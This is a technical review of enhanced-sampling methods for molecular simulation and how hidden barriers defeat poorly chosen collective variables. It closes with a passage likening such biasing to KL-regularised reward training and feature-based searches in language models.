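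*Acceleration of Molecular Simulations by Parametric Time-Lagged tSNE Metadynamics* reports simulations of Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids that folds about once every 17 µs without bias. Metadynamics on variables learned by a neural network produced no folding. With an extra variable that measures helix content, the protein folded once in 1.3 µs. Parallel tempering with only the learned variables produced ten foldings in 200 ns, but it ran 32 copies, for a total of 6.4 µs. That is one folding per 0.64 µs of simulation, which is 27 times the unbiased rate but only about twice the rate of metadynamics with the extra variable, a rate estimated from a single folding. These figures also exclude the long unbiased simulation used to train the network.

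### Entropic barriers and large systems

Heating helps only with the part of a barrier that comes from energy. In units of kT, a free-energy barrier is

ΔF/kT = ΔH/kT − ΔS/k

where ΔH is the enthalpy needed to reach the top and ΔS is the change in entropy. A higher temperature shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Suppose that a drug can leave its pocket only through a narrow gap, and that one in 3.3 million of its configurations lies in this gap. The barrier is then 15 kT, all of it entropic. At 600 K the gap is no wider and the barrier is still 15 kT. The drug escapes sooner only because its atoms move about 40% faster.

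Proteins lose a lot of entropy when they fold. In *OneOPES, a Combined Enhanced Sampling Method to Rule Them All*, Rizzi, Aureli and colleagues (2023) estimated that folding lowers the enthalpy of the small protein chignolin by 32 kJ/mol, but that the loss of entropy offsets 27 kJ/mol of this. Heat therefore helps a hot copy unfold but doesn't similarly help it find the folded shape. A metadynamics bias can lower an entropic barrier if the collective variable leads through it, which is one reason to combine such a bias with hot copies.

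Large systems also need more copies. Two copies swap often only if their ranges of potential energy overlap. The average energy grows in proportion to the number of atoms N, but its fluctuations grow only as √N. The temperatures must therefore be closer together in larger systems, and the number of copies needed increases roughly as √N. In *PLUMED Masterclass 21.5* (Bussi, 2021), a set of exercises on alanine dipeptide in vacuum, four copies span 300 to 800 K. By this scaling, a system of protein and water with a thousand times as many atoms would need around a hundred copies for the same range.

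One remedy, the well-tempered ensemble, uses well-tempered metadynamics to bias the potential energy. The bias widens the energy fluctuations of each copy and divides the energy term in Δ by the bias factor γ. With γ = 10, a term of −10 becomes −1, which raises the fraction of swaps accepted from about one in 22,000 to 37%.

Another remedy is to heat only part of the system. Solute tempering weakens the interactions of the protein or drug, as if it were hot, while the water around it stays cold. The number of simulation copies needed then depends mainly on the size of the solute. *Exploring the Protein G Helix Free Energy Surface by Solute Tempering Metadynamics* (2007) applied the method to a helix of 20 amino acids and found that it took less computation than metadynamics with ordinary parallel tempering. Solute tempering assumes that the slow motion belongs to the heated part. In the membrane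 simulations described earlier, the missing motion was a rearrangement of the lipids, so weakening only the interactions within arginine would have done little to speed it up.

The copies can also differ in bias instead of temperature. Kannan and Zacharias (2009), in *Folding of Trp-cage Mini Protein ...*, compared 16 copies of the protein at different temperatures with five copies under different biasing potentials. Both sets reached near-native structures within 10 to 20 ns and showed similar intermediates, but the biased copies needed less than a third as much computation. Collective variable tempering also varies the bias between copies, using metadynamics. It biases many variables at once, such as all the dihedral angles of a molecule, each with its own one-dimensional bias. The bias factor starts at one, which leaves the first copy unbiased, and rises from copy to copy.

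### A different variable in each copy

Bias exchange requires a list of candidate variables but no decision about which of them matters. All copies run at the same temperature, and each builds a metadynamics bias on a different variable. At intervals, the program proposes a swap between two copies. The potential energies cancel because the temperatures are equal, so the decision depends on how much bias each configuration would have in the other copy:

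Δ = [Vᵢ(xᵢ) − Vᵢ(xⱼ) + Vⱼ(xⱼ) − Vⱼ(xᵢ)]/kT

Suppose one copy biases s and another biases y, the motion with the hidden barrier. The second copy soon crosses along y, and a swap then gives the first copy a configuration in the other hidden state. Many users add an unbiased copy, which receives configurations from all the others and gives equilibrium populations without reweighting.

When each variable is biased separately, the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of variables. If 20 Gaussians fill a well along one variable, five separate biases need 100, but a joint bias on all five would need 3.2 million. *Free Energy Landscape and Multiple Folding Pathways of an H-Type RNA Pseudoknot* used five biased copies and one unbiased copy to study an RNA molecule with two interlocking folds. The biased variables were three counts of hydrogen bonds, the radius of gyration and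 the potential energy. Each copy ran for 500 ns, for a total of 3 µs.

The list of variables must still contain every slow motion. In one of Bussi's exercises, one copy of alanine dipeptide is biased along φ, another along ψ, and a third is unbiased. Bussi notes that a useless variable does no harm. Without the copy biased along φ, however, neither remaining copy would be likely to cross the barrier along φ in a short run, so the calculated populations would depend on the starting structures, as with umbrella windows. Bias exchange can also fail if only a combination of variables describes the transition, because each copy flattens the landscape along one variable at a time.

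### Windows and walkers

Exchange between umbrella windows does not raise the temperature or bias a new variable, so it cannot lower a hidden barrier. Exchange helps if the barrier is already low at some value of s. In the earlier example of two parallel channels, a replica that stays in a middle window takes 3.3 µs to change channels. If swaps move it freely through ten windows, one of which covers the low part of the barrier, it changes channels about every 1.5 ns.

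This requires the replicas to travel between windows. Bussi shows a run with 32 windows along φ in which the program accepted between 8 and 36% of the proposed swaps for almost every pair of neighbours, but only 1% for one pair. That low rate nearly split the windows into two separate simulations. Neighbours can also swap often without any replica travelling far, so Bussi recommends following each replica through all the windows. Exchange did help in the cardiolipin calculation described earlier.

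*Lambda-ABF* (2023) relies on the same effect in alchemical simulations, which use a parameter λ to gradually switch a molecule's interactions on or off. The program lets λ change during the run because hidden barriers may be lower at some values than at others. For example, weakening a drug's interactions with its pocket may free a group of atoms that those interactions had held in place. The method also runs several walkers, which are copies of the simulation.

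Walkers are copies of the system that add Gaussians to a single shared bias, so the landscape fills in less time. *Free-energy landscape of polymer-crystal polymorphism* (2020) used two, each started from a different crystal form of the same polymer. *Ceramide-1-phosphate transfer protein enhances lipid transport by disrupting hydrophobic lipid–membrane contacts*, a study of a protein that carries lipids between membranes, used 20 walkers for a total of 22.8 µs of simulation. Some started with the lipid bound and some without it, and by the end the two groups had mixed along the two variables that the researchers monitored. The bias settled after 500 ns per walker, and the profiles barely changed between 760 and 1,140 ns.

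Using multiple walkers reduces waiting time more than it reduces computation. If a hidden barrier takes 3.3 µs on average to cross, 20 walkers of 500 ns each would cross it about three times in total, as often as a single 10 µs run. With so few crossings, the number of walkers in each hidden state would still depend largely on where the researcher started them. Multiple walkers do help when parallel channels meet at an accessible value of s, as in the deca-alanine simulations.

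### A second bias on the force

The orthogonal space random walk, which Zheng, Chen and Yang introduced in 2008, uses the force along the chosen variable s to detect surroundings that adapt slowly. When s changes before its surroundings have adapted, they pull it back or push it onward. Biasing this force can therefore move the surroundings even if nobody has identified the motion involved.

Zheng, Chen and Yang developed the method for alchemical simulations, where the variable is λ and the force is F = ∂U/∂λ. *Crystal Polymorph Search in the NPT Ensemble via a Deposition/Sublimation Alchemical Path* uses a later version, orthogonal space tempering, to search for the different crystal forms of a drug. The simulation runs with the energy

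U(x, λ) + f(λ) + g(λ, F)

and the program builds the two biases together:

1. It calculates F for the current configuration and adds a two-dimensional Gaussian to g at the point (λ, F). This discourages the system from returning to the same force at the same λ.
2. At each λ, it calculates the average force from g. Each value of F has the weight exp(g/kT), because g is highest where the system would spend most of its time without the bias.
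3. It integrates the average force over λ to obtain the free-energy profile and sets f to minus this profile, which flattens the landscape along λ.
4. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller Gaussians.

The example tabulated earlier shows why this can work. If λ replaces s and each profile is a straight line, the average force is +4 kT across the range in hidden state 0 and −5 kT in state 1. A molecule trapped in state 0 keeps producing forces around +4 kT. Gaussians accumulate around that value until other force values become more favourable, and the molecule may have to change state to reach them.

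The method depends on this link between the force and the hidden motion. Paz and colleagues point out that orthogonal-space methods can cross only hidden barriers that are strongly coupled to the chosen variable. If there is no coupling, the free-energy profile is right anyway, as shown earlier. The difficult cases are weakly coupled motions, which can still shift the profile by a few kT, but whose effect on the force may be lost among the much larger fluctuations that fast atoms cause. The second bias also adds a dimension, so filling the space takes many more Gaussians. In the crystal search, the barriers of concern were to rotation around bonds within the drug, and a bias on the path from vapour to crystal does not lower them. Such rotations change how the molecule fits its neighbours, so they are probably coupled to the force to some degree.

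### OneOPES and a direct comparison

OneOPES combines heating, bias exchange and the fast-changing OPES-explore bias in eight copies, numbered 0 to 7. Rizzi and colleagues build it up in layers:

1. All eight copies have an OPES-explore bias on the main collective variables. Each copy builds its own.
2. Copies 1 to 7 can have additional, weaker biases on other variables, such as the number of water molecules near a binding site. These biases are limited to 3 kJ/mol, a little over 1 kT, and change more slowly than the main one.
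3. Copies 4 to 7 also have a bias on the potential energy that makes them sample a range of temperatures.
4. Neighbouring copies regularly attempt to swap configurations, and the researcher calculates the free energy from copy 0, which has only the main bias.

The heating can be gentle, which reduces the risk of unfolding the protein. In simulations of the digestive enzyme trypsin binding the small molecule benzamidine, the four hottest copies ran at 310, 330, 350 and 370 K. At 370 K, an energy barrier of 15 kT at 298 K falls to about 12 kT, which makes crossings about 18 times faster.

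Rizzi and colleagues compared OneOPES with metadynamics plus parallel tempering in the well-tempered ensemble. They deliberately chose imperfect variables and ran each method five times on each system. The times below are per copy:

| System and main variable | Reference ΔF (kJ/mol) | Tempered metadynamics | OneOPES | OneOPES with extra variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide, ψ only | 8.9 | slightly too low | closer to the reference | close after about 10 ns |
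| Trypsin and benzamidine, position of the ligand | 26.6 | clearly shifted | much closer, and sooner | stable after about 100 ns |
| Chignolin, a combination of six contacts | 3.6 | within 0.5 kT after about 150 ns, then a slight drift | similar | faster, but slightly shifted |

The alanine dipeptide result, from eight copies of 50 ns each (0.4 µs in total), is a large improvement over an ordinary bias on ψ, which in earlier work had produced only a handful of transitions in 5 µs. In the trypsin simulations, the neglected slow motion was that of water molecules in and around the binding site. Tempered metadynamics came closest to the reference when Rizzi and colleagues discarded at least 60% of each run, so it would probably have reached the right answer with more time. For chignolin, OneOPES without extra variables had no clear advantage.

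Rizzi and colleagues developed OneOPES and chose the settings for its competitor, although they matched the two as closely as they could. Hénin and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend on the application, the parameters and the user's expertise. Even so, this comparison is better evidence than speed-ups from separate studies, because it used the same systems, variables and references for both methods.

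The choice of main variable still affects the result. When Rizzi and colleagues replaced the chignolin variable with two poorer ones (the deviation from a reference structure and the radius of gyration), the free energy became much noisier and agreed only qualitatively with the reference. They expect OneOPES to fail with variables that are irrelevant to the process. Poor variables also make the free energy in the transition region unreliable, because copy 0 often receives configurations that have already crossed the barrier in a hotter copy and so collects few samples from the top of the barrier. The estimated barrier height can then be wrong even when the free-energy difference between the states is right.

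*Host–Guest Binding Free Energies à la Carte* (Febrer Martinez, Rizzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of an automated version, on 37 pairs of small molecules in which a ring- or bowl-shaped "host" binds a "guest". The main variables were the guest's position and orientation. Up to seven extra biases acted on the water around the two molecules, and on slow dihedral angles of the guest where these existed. The results converged well even when the guest started outside the host, which let the team compare force fields without confusing a force-field error with a sampling error. However, the protocol does include knowledge of the missing motions, because the team chose water and dihedral angles based on earlier work showing that these are often slow.

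### Restarting unsuccessful runs

Stochastic resetting needs no additional variable and no high-temperature copies of the system. In the version by Blumer and colleagues, the program stops a metadynamics run at a random time, deletes the bias, and restarts from the same starting position with new velocities. It repeats this until the molecule reaches the target state. The total time includes the failed attempts.

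Restarting helps if some runs succeed quickly while others wander off or build up a bias in the wrong place. For restarts at a constant rate r, the average total time is

⟨τ⟩ᵣ = [1 − f(r)] / [r f(r)], with f(r) = ⟨exp(−rτ)⟩

where τ is the time that a run without restarts needs to reach the target. A researcher can therefore predict the benefit from existing runs, and about a hundred are enough to find the best restart rate. A small rate always helps if the standard deviation of τ is larger than its mean.

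If the molecule escapes at a constant rate, τ has an exponential distribution with mean τ₀. Then f(r) = 1/(1 + rτ₀), and the formula gives ⟨τ⟩ᵣ = τ₀ for every r. Restarts therefore don't shorten the mean time to escape over a hidden barrier under a static bias. They help in metadynamics because its growing bias can make the escape times vary much more.

Blumer and colleagues measured this on alanine tetrapeptide, which takes about 5.6 µs on average to change between two of its shapes without a bias. Metadynamics on the best angle made the change more than 10,000 times faster, and restarts brought no further gain. A bias on a poor angle made it only about four times faster, and the waiting times varied widely, with a standard deviation three times their mean. Adding restarts made the change about 133 times faster again, for a total speedup of roughly 530. This was still at least 19 times slower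 than with the best angle, whereas the almost complete recovery mentioned earlier came from a two-dimensional model.

These tests measured how long it took to first reach a known target. Every restart deletes the bias, so the runs do not build up a converged free-energy profile. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* (2025) cites several later extensions, including "informed" resetting and a way to infer kinetics when the waiting times are not exponential.

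### Generative models

A generative model could avoid waiting for barrier crossings, because it produces each configuration directly instead of moving there step by step. However, it still has to learn where the states are. If the training data come from a simulation trapped in one hidden state, they contain no configurations from the other.

How a model transforms its samples also matters. *Teleported free energy simulations* (Carbone, 2026) examines methods that add a continuous flow to a simulation so that the molecules keep up with a changing energy landscape. To move probability from one basin to another, such a flow must carry it through the region between them, where the density is almost zero. This becomes harder as the barrier rises, and impossible if the basins are effectively disconnected. Carbone's alternative leads to an exact relation of the same form as the Jarzynski equality.

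Generative models can also help a biased simulation indirectly. *Learning Collective Variables from BioEmu with Time-Lagged Generation* (2025) learns variables from BioEmu, a model that generates protein structures, and tests them with OPES on three fast-folding proteins. It compares the resulting free energies with those from long unbiased simulations. For each comparison, the researchers ran four simulations and excluded the one whose final free-energy difference was furthest from the mean. This reduces noise, but if a hidden barrier traps three runs and the fourth crosses it, the excluded run is the only one that has found the missing state.

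## Can the missing variable be learned from the simulation itself?

Heating, additional biases and restarts speed up a hidden motion without identifying it. A more ambitious approach uses a neural network to find the slow motion in the simulation data, then biases that motion directly. This works well once the data contain a few crossings of the hidden barrier. Some newer methods try to predict the slow motions without any crossings, from how a molecule vibrates or loses heat in a single state.

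### The circular problem

A network can learn only about transitions that occur in its training data, and a poor CV prevents the transitions the network needs to learn. Gökdemir and Rydzewski (2024), in *Machine Learning of Slow Collective Variables and Enhanced Sampling via Spatial Techniques*, call this "a circular dependency between sampling and learning". They add that nobody can know whether the data cover every state sufficiently.

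Many learning methods look for the variable whose autocorrelation, the correlation between its value at one time and its value a fixed lag later, decays most slowly. This can mislead for the earlier molecule with a hidden barrier of 15 kT along y. In a 100 ns run with a flattening bias on s, the molecule diffuses along s in about 100 ps, so the autocorrelation of s at a lag of 100 ps is roughly exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. If the molecule never leaves state 0, y only fluctuates within one well. Suppose these fluctuations decorrelate within a picosecond. The autocorrelation of y after 100 ps is then practically zero, so the analysis classes y as fast even though crossing its barrier is the slowest motion in the molecule.

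If y switches once, halfway through the run, only one pair of snapshots in a thousand spans the jump, so the autocorrelation of y rises to about 0.998. This corresponds to a relaxation time of 50 ns, whereas the true value is 1.6 µs, half the average wait, because the molecule can switch in both directions. The estimate is far too short, but it is still much longer than the one for s. A single crossing can therefore be enough to identify the missing variable, but this run has only a 3% chance of containing one.

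### Alternating between learning and sampling

Most methods are iterative, in an attempt to get around this circularity. The researcher trains a network on whatever data exist, runs a simulation biased along the learned variable, adds the new data to the old and trains again. The first variable doesn't have to be good, but biasing it does have to produce configurations missing from the existing data.

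Early rounds often require a less demanding goal than finding the slow modes. Trizio and colleagues describe two options, training a network to distinguish known states or training an autoencoder to compress the structures. An autoencoder reduces each configuration to a few values in a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct the configuration from them. Those values serve as the CVs. This method needs neither barrier crossings nor a list of states, but it captures the largest structural changes in the data, which may not be the slowest. For example, the loose end of a protein chain can swing widely within nanoseconds, while a ring flip that hardly changes the overall shape takes microseconds.

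Iteration also changes the data the network learns from. Belkacemi, Gkeka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Chasing collective variables using autoencoders and biased trajectories* that each round samples a different biased distribution, so the network minimises a different error each time. The variable may then never settle, and there is no clear rule for when to stop. Belkacemi and colleagues correct this by reweighting the samples before each round of training, but this gives little weight to transition states, which Trizio and colleagues consider especially informative for the CV.

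Zhang and Chen use a compromise in active enhanced sampling, the method that relearned the variables for met-enkephalin in the comparison described earlier. Each iteration has four steps:

1. A short well-tempered metadynamics run produces samples, which the program reweights. In the first iteration, the run can use any variables.
2. The program thins out the samples by enforcing a minimum distance between them, so that the valleys do not dominate. It then assigns each remaining sample the probability it would have at a higher temperature, which gives rarely visited regions more influence.
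3. A neural network learns new CVs from these samples.
4. The program maps all earlier samples onto the new CVs, constructs a starting bias from them and begins the next metadynamics run.

In step 3, the program imagines a random walker that hops from sample to sample. The probability of a hop from sample i to sample j is

Mᵢⱼ ∝ wⱼ Kᵢⱼ / √(pᵢ pⱼ)

where Kᵢⱼ is a Gaussian function of the distance between the two samples in a set of input angles, p is the density of samples and w is the reweighting factor. The network places the samples in two dimensions and calculates a second set of hop probabilities, M′ᵢⱼ, from their new distances. Training minimises

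C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ ln(Mᵢⱼ/M′ᵢⱼ)

which is the relative entropy between the two sets. If two groups of configurations are far apart in the input angles, hops between them are improbable, and the network has to keep the groups apart in the new variables too. This separates states that a poor variable had merged.

For alanine dipeptide, Zhang and Chen started with 0.5 ns of metadynamics on the radius of gyration and the number of hydrogen bonds, the pair that hides the C7ax state, and followed it with runs of 1 ns each. After seven iterations and 6.5 ns in total, the reweighted landscape contained all four minima with the correct free energies. They then tested the variables from each iteration in separate 100 ns runs. The molecule left C7ax faster with each improvement in the variables, and with those from the seventh iteration it left as fast as it did under a bias on φ and ψ.

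For met-enkephalin, Zhang and Chen began with 20 ns on three hand-picked variables and continued with eight iterations of 100 ns, each using two learned variables and the radius of gyration. The number of distinct shapes grew almost linearly throughout these 820 ns, whereas its growth slowed in the 1 µs comparison run. This count somewhat favours the learned variables, because it distinguishes shapes by the same ten backbone angles from which the network learned. In a second test, less open to this objection, they measured how long the peptide took to change its structure by one ångström in separate 400 ns runs, using only the last 200 ns, when the bias had already filled the low valleys. The learned variables still gave faster changes than the hand-picked ones.

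In both cases, a person had supplied the input angles. For alanine dipeptide, these were φ, ψ and two other dihedral angles, so they already included the variable missing from the initial bias. The method's derivation assumes that the inputs describe all the slow motions. Both molecules were also in the gas phase, where no water or membrane could rearrange slowly. The results show that a network can recover from a poor initial bias if its inputs describe the slow motions.

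### Learning what is still slow in a biased run

Deep-TICA, which Bonati, Piccini and Parrinello (2021) introduced in *Deep Learning the Slow Modes for Rare Events Sampling*, uses the order in which configurations occur as well as their shapes. In theory, any deviation from equilibrium is a sum of modes that each decay at their own rate. Over a lag τ, mode i shrinks by the factor

λᵢ = exp(−τ/tᵢ)

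where tᵢ is its relaxation time. The slowest mode has the largest λ and is the one most worth biasing. It cannot be calculated exactly for a large molecule, but a variational principle helps. For any trial function f(x) with an average of zero,

⟨f(t) f(t + τ)⟩ / ⟨f(t)²⟩ ≤ λ₁

so the function with the highest autocorrelation is the best available approximation to the slowest mode. Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) searches among linear combinations of chosen quantities, such as distances between atoms. Deep-TICA first passes these quantities through a neural network and trains it to make the resulting λ values as large as possible.

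The training data come from a biased run, so the correlations need a correction. Bonati and colleagues stretch the time axis according to the bias:

dt′ = exp(V/kT) dt

An ordinary average over the stretched time t′ equals the reweighted average from the first section. Deep-TICA computes all its correlations between configurations a fixed lag apart in t′. Using t′ this way requires a quasi-static bias, which is one reason for choosing OPES.

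The stretched time restores the equilibrium weights but not the molecule's natural speed. Motions that the first bias accelerated still appear fast, so the leading mode is the motion that remains slow despite the bias, which is the one behind the hidden barrier. The next simulation therefore keeps the old bias, frozen in its final form, and adds a new one along the learned variable.

Bonati and colleagues tested this on alanine dipeptide, starting from the deliberately poor 5 µs run mentioned earlier, which biased only ψ. That run produced a handful of transitions, not many more than the first section's rough estimate for an unbiased run. They then trained Deep-TICA on the 45 distances between the molecule's heavy atoms, without φ as an input. With the resulting variable, the free-energy difference converged in about 1 ns. Almost all the simulation time was therefore spent waiting for the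 first few crossings, a wait the method does not shorten.

In such a case, a better source of crossings helps far more than a better network. In a second test, the initial run used no CV but sampled temperatures from 300 to 600 K with OPES, and 50 ns was enough. Transitions occurred about every 3 ns in this run and about every 25 ps once a bias on the learned variable was added.

For chignolin, the initial data came from eight copies that covered 270 to 700 K for 250 ns each and folded only a few times. Bonati and colleagues first gave the network all 4,278 distances between heavy atoms. Later keeping only the 210 most relevant lowered the leading λ by just 0.5%. Folding became 20 times more frequent, and the free energies agreed very well with an unbiased reference trajectory of 106 µs.

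Silicon crystallisation shows how Deep-TICA can improve on a variable that separates the end states but misses the transition state. The initial variable was a classifier trained to distinguish the liquid from the crystal. Over almost its whole range, the system was either fully liquid or fully crystalline, so the variable barely distinguished the stages in between, and the simulation had difficulty returning to the liquid. Deep-TICA used the same 95 input quantities but learned from the few transitions in that simulation. Its variable increased in proportion to the number of crystalline atoms, and the free energy converged within 20 ns.

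### Raw coordinates and committors

Any list of input distances or angles can also omit a slow motion. Belkacemi and colleagues avoid preselected variables, but they mention that researchers commonly remove water molecules and hydrogen atoms from the data before training because their motions are often considered irrelevant. In the membrane simulations described earlier, removing the lipids in the same way would have removed the hidden barrier from the training data.

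*Descriptors-free Collective Variables From Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of descriptors with the atomic coordinates. Each atom becomes a node in a graph, connected to all atoms within a cutoff distance. The nodes repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours, and the network averages the results into one CV. The CV's value doesn't change if the whole system rotates or if two identical atoms swap places. The second property matters for water, where any molecule can take over the role of any other. Distances to particular water molecules would change after such a swap, even though the system's state had not.

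Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on alanine dipeptide, on a sodium and a chloride ion separating in water, and on a simple reaction in which a methyl group moves within a molecule. The learned variables gave robust free energies for all three. These are small systems with well-understood transitions. Trizio and colleagues warn that graph networks require much more computation than networks that take a list of inputs. The circular problem also remains, because the training used either configurations from known states or trajectories that contained the transitions.

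Other methods train a network to approximate the committor, the probability that a trajectory reaches state B before state A. Trizio and colleagues give it as an example of a variable that meets all their requirements, because it is a single number, separates the two states, and follows the transition over the barrier. However, *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) disputes that the committor is the perfect or exact reaction coordinate.

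A committor can miss hidden barriers because it describes only the transition between the two states that define it. Suppose that a third state, C, is connected only to A, across a barrier. A trajectory from C must pass through A before it can reach B, so the committor is zero in both A and C. Even a bias on the exact committor could not push the molecule from A to C. If C is ten times as probable as A, a run that never reaches C underestimates the population on A's side by a factor of 11, an error of 2.4 kT. A slow-mode method such as Deep-TICA could identify the motion between A and C, but only if the data contained it.

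### True reaction coordinates from one structure

Li and Ma (2024), in *Enhanced Sampling of Protein Conformational Changes via True Reaction Coordinates*, try to learn the missing variable from a simulation without any transition. They define true reaction coordinates as the few coordinates that fully determine the committor. They hypothesize that a protein sheds excess energy along the same coordinates that carry it over a barrier. If so, a few picoseconds of cooling contain the information that would otherwise have to come from rare crossings.

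To find these coordinates, they measure the energy flow through each coordinate qᵢ, which is the mechanical work done on it:

ΔWᵢ = −∫ (∂U/∂qᵢ) dqᵢ

A coordinate that has to climb a barrier should have a large flow. But each important motion is spread over many ordinary backbone angles, so Li and Ma collect the products of every force with every displacement in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. The directions with the largest flows are the candidates.

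Thousands of short simulations of the enzyme HIV protease heated the bound molecule by 400 K and followed the energy for 5 ps. Six or seven directions stood out clearly. Ma's group had earlier studied the protease in a simplified solvent and derived six true reaction coordinates from real transitions. The directions from energy relaxation in the same system were almost identical to those six. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it concerns one motion of one protein.

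Pulling along these coordinates opened the protease's two flaps, which cover its binding site, within 20 ps. Unbiased simulations had needed 5.8 µs per opening, 290,000 times as long. The drug darunavir was leaving the protein after 200 ps, although its measured half-life there is 8.9 × 10⁵ seconds, or about ten days. The reported acceleration of 10¹⁵ comes from comparing these last two times.

Such a number does not measure the quality of a variable, because a strong enough force can make almost any transition fast. When Li and Ma pulled a bound peptide out along its distance from the binding site, a common hand-picked variable, it left in 1.4 ns, only seven times as long. But the peptide forced its way between flaps that had merely bent, to a separation of 1.8 nm, whereas in unbiased transitions the flaps swung open to about 3 nm. Metadynamics on the same distance gave a similar path, but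 to get a result within 2 ns, Li and Ma had to use Gaussians of 2,000 kJ/mol, roughly 800 kT and 10,000 times the recommended height. That run is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary metadynamics would do with more time.

The stronger evidence comes from unbiased trajectories, which Li and Ma started in pairs, with opposite velocities, from configurations in the pulled runs. If one member of a pair reaches the bound state and the other reaches the unbound state, the two form a natural transition. For a configuration with committor p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Li and Ma tried five pairs per configuration and obtained complete transitions for both darunavir and the peptide. A configuration with a committor of only 0.05 would succeed within five pairs 39% of the time, so a success shows that a configuration is near the transition state, but not that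 it is exactly on it. A success also doesn't show that most molecules take this route.

The free energies are much less reliable. Li and Ma's way of applying the bias does not permit reweighting, so they calculated a profile for flap opening by umbrella sampling along one of the coordinates. They used 14 windows of 1 ns each, started from snapshots of a pulled trajectory, and estimated the error by bootstrapping. The membrane studies found errors of many kcal/mol with pulled starting structures and bootstrapped error bars, even when the windows were a hundred times as long. The coordinates also combine only backbone angles, so they cannot represent a slow rearrangement of side chains or water.

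### Known motions and new ones

A method can be tested on known transitions, but it helps with hidden barriers only if it finds motions that nobody had thought to bias. In *Fast sampling of protein conformational dynamics*, Sauer, Mondal and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test on known transitions. Like Li and Ma, they learn from a protein that stays in one state. They extract its softest collective vibrations from 20 ns of unbiased simulation and use two of them as CVs. These vibrations take only about 3 ps per cycle, so even a short run contains thousands of cycles, and five independent runs gave similar vibrations.

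The test covered five proteins with well-studied motions, including HIV protease and the cancer-related protein KRAS. In 22 of 25 metadynamics runs, the protein moved between the previously reported states within 100 ns, and in the other three it did so when the run was extended to 160 ns. For two proteins, the simulated minima were shifted by a constant amount from the reported structures, and these counts allow for that shift.

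There were also signs of hidden barriers. The open and closed states of KRAS overlapped in the two learned variables. For two other proteins, the landscapes depended on whether the bias acted on the vibrations or on hand-picked distances and angles. Sauer and colleagues interpret this as incomplete sampling in at least one case. They report a standard error below 3 kJ/mol (0.7 kcal/mol) from 20 runs per protein. For each protein, all 20 runs started from snapshots of one 100 ns trajectory and used the same two vibrations, so they could share an error that the standard error does not include.

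No method of this kind can work for every molecule. If two molecules differ only behind a high barrier, their vibrations and heat flow on the near side are identical, so these methods learn the same variables for both. The methods rely on the softest or most energy-carrying motions of real proteins, which tend to lead towards other functional states. *Exploring Chemistry and Catalysis by Biasing Skewed Distributions via Deep Learning* (2026) presents a method for chemical reactions that instead looks for directions along which the distribution of configurations is lopsided.

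Researchers had long known about most of the barriers in this section, such as those involving φ in alanine dipeptide, the folding of chignolin and the flaps of HIV protease. Active enhanced sampling separated less familiar states in met-enkephalin, but these lay within a space of ten angles that a person had chosen.

For chignolin, Deep-TICA's second variable divided the folded state according to the positions of two threonine side chains, a distinction that variables based only on the backbone would miss. The side chains switch within nanoseconds at 340 K but more slowly at lower temperatures, where this switching could involve a hidden barrier. Deep-TICA revealed the distinction without using prior knowledge of the structure, but an earlier study of a closely related chignolin had already described the hydrogen bond that stabilises the most common arrangement.

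The best candidate for an unsuspected motion is in PDZ2, a small protein domain that binds the ends of other proteins. Its structure is virtually the same with and without a bound peptide, so comparing the two doesn't reveal which motion to bias. Unbinding takes an estimated 10 to 100 ms, and earlier simulations totalling 0.5 ms had shown neither unbinding nor any noticeable shape change. Starting from the one known structure, Li and Ma obtained unbiased unbinding trajectories in which a cleft away from the binding groove first widened from 8 to 12 Å. The groove then opened from 10 to 16 Å and released the peptide. The protein returned to its original shape within 10 ns, which would explain why experiments had not detected the change.

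Li and Ma also propose that this motion explains why partners that attach elsewhere on PDZ domains make them bind peptides more strongly. In their account, the partners obstruct the opening and so slow the peptide's release. But an obstacle that raises only the free energy of the transition state slows binding by the same factor and leaves the binding strength unchanged. To strengthen binding, the partners would also have to alter the relative free energies of the bound and unbound states, which the trajectories do not measure. *From Structure to Function*, a 2026 conference abstract on the same line of work, extends the approach to HIV reverse transcriptase. For PDZ2, an experiment that locks the cleft shut and measures the binding and release rates would test whether the peptide needs this opening to leave.

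## What follows for searches and interventions guided by interpretable features of neural networks?

Researchers also explore and control neural networks through a few chosen quantities, which can leave out something important, as collective variables can. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from long lists of numbers called activations. An interpretable feature is a direction in the space of these activations, or a single unit, that people can name, such as "refusal" or "baseball". A developer can reward a network during training for showing a feature, search for unusual outputs along it, or add its direction to the activations while the network runs, which is called activation steering. The parallel with biased simulations is exact for an idealised form of training, holds for some searches and mostly fails for steering.

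### Where the mathematics is the same

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an output x, a reward R(x) scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A penalty keeps the new distribution of outputs, π, close to the original one, p. Training tries to maximise

⟨R(x)⟩_π − β H(π|p)

where H is the relative entropy, already familiar from the convergence proofs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is called KL-regularised training, because another name for the relative entropy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero:

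R(x) − β [ln(π(x)/p(x)) + 1] + c = 0

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for π(x) gives

π*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(R(x)/β)

According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any other distribution falls short of the maximum by β H(π|π*), so the optimum is unique. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues use methods from molecular simulation to sample rare outputs from a distribution of the same form. They note that training from human feedback has the same objective as this sampling.

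Suppose the reward depends only on one feature s of the output, so that R(x) = r(s(x)). Then r(s)/β takes the place of −V(s)/kT, and outputs with the same s keep their relative probabilities, as configurations with the same s do under a bias potential. This last step is an inference from the formula, and Dorman and colleagues do not discuss it.

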